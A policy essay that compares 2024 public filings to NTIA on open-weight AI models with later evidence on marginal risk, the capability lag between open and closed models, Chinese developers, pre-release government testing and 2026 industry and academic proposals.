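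Withers's filing is probably the closest to Hammond's 2023 view. Both were relaxed about weaker models and worried about the most capable ones. Both expected the cost of training to keep most developers away from the frontier; Withers thought it would pass $1 billion within a few years if spending trends continued. The main difference is that China is central to Withers's argument and absent from Hammond's. Withers was also willing to discourage some releases. The Center for AI Policy's filing is also close, since it called for better monitoring and forecasting, which serve the same purpose as Hammond's disclosure rule, but it also recommended a restriction that he never proposed.

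Castro's filing differs most from FAI's, even though both men opposed heavy rules on existing AI and neither proposed restricting open weights. Castro rejected nearly every step of Hammond's case for overseeing stronger models. Hammond wanted a compute threshold, but Castro saw no evidence that models above one pose new risks that call for special treatment. Hammond expected larger models to develop new kinds of ability, while Castro cited research suggesting that sudden new abilities were less likely than people had thought. Castro wanted regulation to focus on specific uses, which Hammond considered inadequate for general systems.

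MIRI's test for releasing weights is much stricter than anything Hammond asked for, but he shared its concern that future systems could be far more dangerous than existing ones. He never said what a developer should have to show before releasing the weights of such a system.

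## Where the filers disagreed and what the evidence shows

In July 2024, NTIA concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later. It advised the government to leave developers free to publish weights for now, collect evidence on particular risks, compare it with set thresholds, and act if a risk crossed one.

NTIA rejected immediate restrictions partly because researchers learn a lot from open models, so a ban would have deprived the government of evidence it needed. It also rejected leaving the matter to the market, which would have made it harder for officials to understand new risks.

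NTIA set a high bar for acting by requiring that marginal risks "substantially outweigh" marginal benefits. This puts the burden of proof on the government, as the Stanford HAI signatories wanted, rather than on the developer, as MIRI wanted. But NTIA favoured more oversight than most opponents of restrictions did. It wanted government to encourage audits of certain closed models, especially the most capable, and to require them where the law allowed. It also wanted criteria for which models need testing before anyone publishes their weights. Hammond had asked for audits of the strongest models a year earlier, so on this point the report is closer to FAI's 2023 view than to Castro's.

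None of the 286 notes in NTIA's report cites FAI. NTIA quoted only some of the 332 filings, so the omission doesn't show what the agency thought of FAI's arguments, but there is no sign that they influenced the report.

### Marginal risk

Much of the 2024 argument about marginal risk drew on one study, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues. They checked whether existing research on seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and disinformation, covered each step of a proper risk assessment. The Stanford HAI filing, which recommended much the same steps to NTIA, summarised the results. For six of the seven, the research left out some steps and gave no persuasive evidence that open models add risk. The exception was child sexual abuse material, where a 2023 study by Thiel and colleagues covered every step and found added risk.

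Kapoor and colleagues were grading studies, and a study that never compares a model with a search engine can't show whether the model adds risk.

NTIA came to similar conclusions. It found that no model at the time, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet already did. It agreed that open models had made the problem of sexual imagery worse. One of its examples was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator with 860 million parameters, less than a tenth of the executive order's minimum as NTIA read it. The best-documented harm therefore came from models that a rule for frontier models would not have covered.

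OpenAI's filing gave NTIA an example that supports keeping weights closed. The company had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and said this would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines. NTIA also concluded from this example that hackers may choose closed models even when open ones are available. Both points seem right to me, in that closed weights let a company catch some attackers but don't keep attackers away.

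Newer evidence has changed the assessment of risk more for cyberattacks than for weapons. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. This shows that powerful open models are available, but not how much more they help an attacker than a closed model with a clever prompt would.

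*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) conceded that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models. It also described research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it, and standard tests often failed to detect the change. A framework built around deliberate misuse could easily overlook that problem.

The 2024 finding of "no persuasive evidence" covers models that are now far behind the frontier, so it is a poor defence of the models people are publishing today. A controlled trial would be much more useful. Researchers could give a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task to three similar groups, one with web search, one with a closed model with its safeguards on, and one with an open model with its safeguards removed. If the open-model group did no better than the closed-model group, opponents of restrictions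 would have a strong case. Investigators could also record which models real attackers used, and whether a closed model had refused them first.

### The lag between closed and open models

NTIA called the time open models take to catch up with closed ones the "policymaking runway", and the 2024 filers disagreed about its length. The Center for AI Policy estimated about a year and a half, based on benchmark scores. Unlearn.AI said six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes open models, thought the lag was shrinking. It said an open model had taken about 28 months to approach GPT-2, but only about eight to rival GPT-3.5. Withers thought rising costs might lengthen the lag again. Meta said no general estimate was possible.

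Researchers have since measured the lag in several ways. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index of general capability. It first found an average lag of three months on this index, and Edwards and Emberson (2026) updated the figure in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page also reports results for cyber capabilities and for reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and separated public ones from those with private questions. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the programmer yaroslavvb (2026), used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

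| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General capability since January 2026 | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General capability, for the open model GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
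| Semafor, on the UK institute, August 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |

Every figure is well below the Center for AI Policy's 18 months. Unlearn.AI's range was closer, though still a little long for general capability. Withers may have been partly right about the direction. Epoch's average rose from three months to four, and the gap in the LessWrong analysis was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. But a one-month change is small, and the lag is still much shorter than most filers thought in 2024.

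Developers can train on public benchmark questions, deliberately or not, which makes a model look better than it is. The figure of eight to ten months from private benchmarks may therefore be the better guide to how open models handle unfamiliar work.

The method of counting also matters. For an open model released on date *D* with a score of *S*, yaroslavvb calculates

gap = *D* − *T*

where *T* is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least *S*. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then scored 60. The gap is also at its smallest on the day of release. If the next open model takes another four months to arrive, a closed capability just above GLM-5.2's level will have had more than seven months without an open rival.

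Even the longer figures leave little time to make policy. About nine months passed between President Biden's order and the NTIA report it called for, and the report only recommended further study. If officials begin that kind of process only after a capability appears in a closed model, an open model will probably have it before they finish.

Hammond's 2023 comment assumed that rising costs would leave only a few companies to watch at the frontier, but costs have not kept the field that small. Tunguz, an investor who writes about technology, recorded two very large Chinese models within four days in July 2026: Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Alibaba previewed one with 2.4 trillion. With Z.ai and DeepSeek, that makes at least four Chinese developers near the frontier. None of them is a small start-up, so cost still keeps most people out. But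 an American disclosure rule would not easily reach any of these developers.

Falling training costs only partly explain how followers keep up with the leading developers. NTIA quoted a rule of thumb that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls to a quarter each year. At that rate, a developer four months behind would pay (1/4)<sup>1/3</sup>, or about 63 percent, of what the leader paid, so matching a billion-dollar project would still cost about $630 million. Followers must also be raising a lot of money, training more efficiently, or learning from the leaders' models.

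One way followers can learn from other models is distillation, using one model's outputs to help train another. Published accounts of what the followers spent and whose outputs they trained on would show whether Hammond was wrong about costs or had only overlooked a way to avoid them.

### China

In 2024 both sides of the argument about China assumed that the United States led in open models. Withers worried that Chinese laboratories would download American weights and get around export controls on chips. NTIA took this concern seriously, noting that many American open models were better than most closed models built elsewhere. It also set out the opposing argument that if foreign companies can build on free American models, they have less reason to build their own or to choose Chinese ones, and the United States gains influence over technical standards. NTIA did not decide which effect was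 larger.

By 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese. Epoch AI ranks Z.ai's GLM-5.3 first among open models for cyber capabilities. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that brought Anthropic, an American developer of closed models, much of its revenue.

Some evidence supports Withers's worry. His own filing reported that leading Chinese laboratories had used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models to reach similar performance. Özcan and colleagues added that Meta's models had allegedly been used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence forbade it. American open weights probably helped Chinese developers in those years, but it is hard to say how much, because the developers might have caught up later without them.

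Whatever happened then, withholding American weights would achieve less now. A Chinese developer gains little from an American open model that is worse than its own. NTIA's approach to marginal risk leads to the same conclusion, since a new release adds little danger if better models are already free to download. A restriction would matter mainly for American models that are better than the best Chinese open ones, and it would delay access to their capabilities by perhaps four to ten months. That delay could be worthwhile for a capability that defenders need time to prepare for, but it's much less than the lasting lead that export controls aim for.

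Withers's compromise, which tied American releases to China's level, holds up rather well. Under it, American developers would now release considerably stronger open models than in 2024 but keep their best models closed.

The argument for keeping the world on American technology has become more urgent, but it still lacks evidence. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in 2025, which shows that developers like open models but not that they care where the models come from. Because the weights are free, a company that has built on an American model can easily switch to a Chinese one when the Chinese one improves, so a lead in downloads may not last or bring much influence.

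Researchers could trace how many leading Chinese models descend from American weights and how many were trained on the outputs of closed American models, a practice called distillation. If distillation is the main channel, restricting open weights would not affect it. Data on which models companies outside the United States and China use, and how often they switch, would test the argument about influence.

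### Monitoring before release

NTIA's plan required the government to detect risks early, but NTIA admitted that the United States could not yet monitor many of them or respond to them. The plan's main idea was to treat closed models as an early warning. If testers find that a closed model can write working cyberattacks, officials can expect an open model to do the same some months later. The US AI Safety Institute, then part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, planned to test leading models before and after release.

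This works even for Chinese models that no American official can examine in advance, as long as an American closed model reaches the capability first. The government could not stop the Chinese release, but it could use the time beforehand to fix vulnerable software or tighten controls on dangerous materials.

Monitoring closed models gives no warning of a capability that appears first in an open model. Evo, an open model for working with DNA, has about 7 billion parameters. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that, within a month of Evo's release, someone had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. People monitoring the large closed chatbots would not have anticipated this. For specialised models like Evo, officials would have to test the open model itself before release and consider what other people could add to it afterwards.

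Federal policy first moved away from NTIA's plan, which relied partly on test results that companies had to report under Biden's order. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Six months later, Özcan and colleagues found that the United States had only voluntary guidelines, and no enforceable framework, for developing or deploying open-weight models. They also noted signs that the White House supported American leadership in open weights.

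According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

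The Anthropic case shows that the government can act quickly against a closed model. Anthropic could withdraw its models and restore them 19 days later because it still controlled the weights. The same action would come too late for an open model, because other people would keep their copies of the weights. Export controls could still block an American company from publishing weights at all, and NTIA had named export law as one possible basis for restrictions. Any such order would probably face a First Amendment challenge.

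With 30 days of early access to a closed model, and open models about four months behind, officials have around five months before an open equivalent appears. If an American open model reached a capability first, they would have only the 30 days, and only if its developer volunteered. If a Chinese open model did, they would have no formal warning. Hammond's proposal for disclosure before training would have given them more notice of American models, but still no formal warning of foreign ones.

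Outsiders can't yet judge how well the new system works. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reports that officials would not disclose details. The government could allow a fair test by publishing, after a delay, what its testers predicted about each closed model and when open models reached the same level. If the testers regularly missed capabilities that users found within weeks, there would be little reason to rely on monitoring.

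### Open weights and limits in 2026

The industry letter that NVIDIA and others published in July 2026 argues for openness with more commercial backing than any 2024 filing had. Its signatories include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but oppose banning them. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models, that closed models can also be breached, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", and they ask policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unlawful copying.

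Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or products built on open models, so they stand to gain from what they recommend. Their arguments still deserve consideration, and the one about defenders is good. A hospital that can't send patient data to an outside company may need a model it can run itself to look for flaws in its systems. But defenders can often use closed models, which are several months ahead of open ones. Delaying the release of open weights would give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers had an equally capable model without safeguards. The argument is also much weaker for biology, because the human body can't be patched like software.

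Özcan and colleagues make the better case for limits, mainly because they propose tiers of openness rather than a general ban. Developers would release the weights of advanced models only when credible evidence shows they can effectively mitigate the risks. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company may consider a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one after minimal testing. They also warn against waiting for proof of harm.

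The two sides disagree most about who should bear the burden of proof when a model's risks are unknown. Under the letter's rule, developers could publish until someone demonstrates harm, while Özcan and colleagues would have developers demonstrate safety first. The Stanford HAI signatories and MIRI had the same disagreement in 2024, and the same answer fits here. The letter's rule should apply to most models, and the stricter rule of Özcan and colleagues to any that might help someone cause mass deaths.

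But their proposal has two practical problems. Developers don't yet have safeguards that reliably survive fine-tuning, so for the most dangerous models, a requirement to show effective mitigation would amount to a ban. The proposal would also need Chinese developers to take part, and international agreement has been hard to get even on broad principles. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, 64 signatories endorsed a declaration that supported open-source AI but didn't address the particular risks of advanced models, and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign it.
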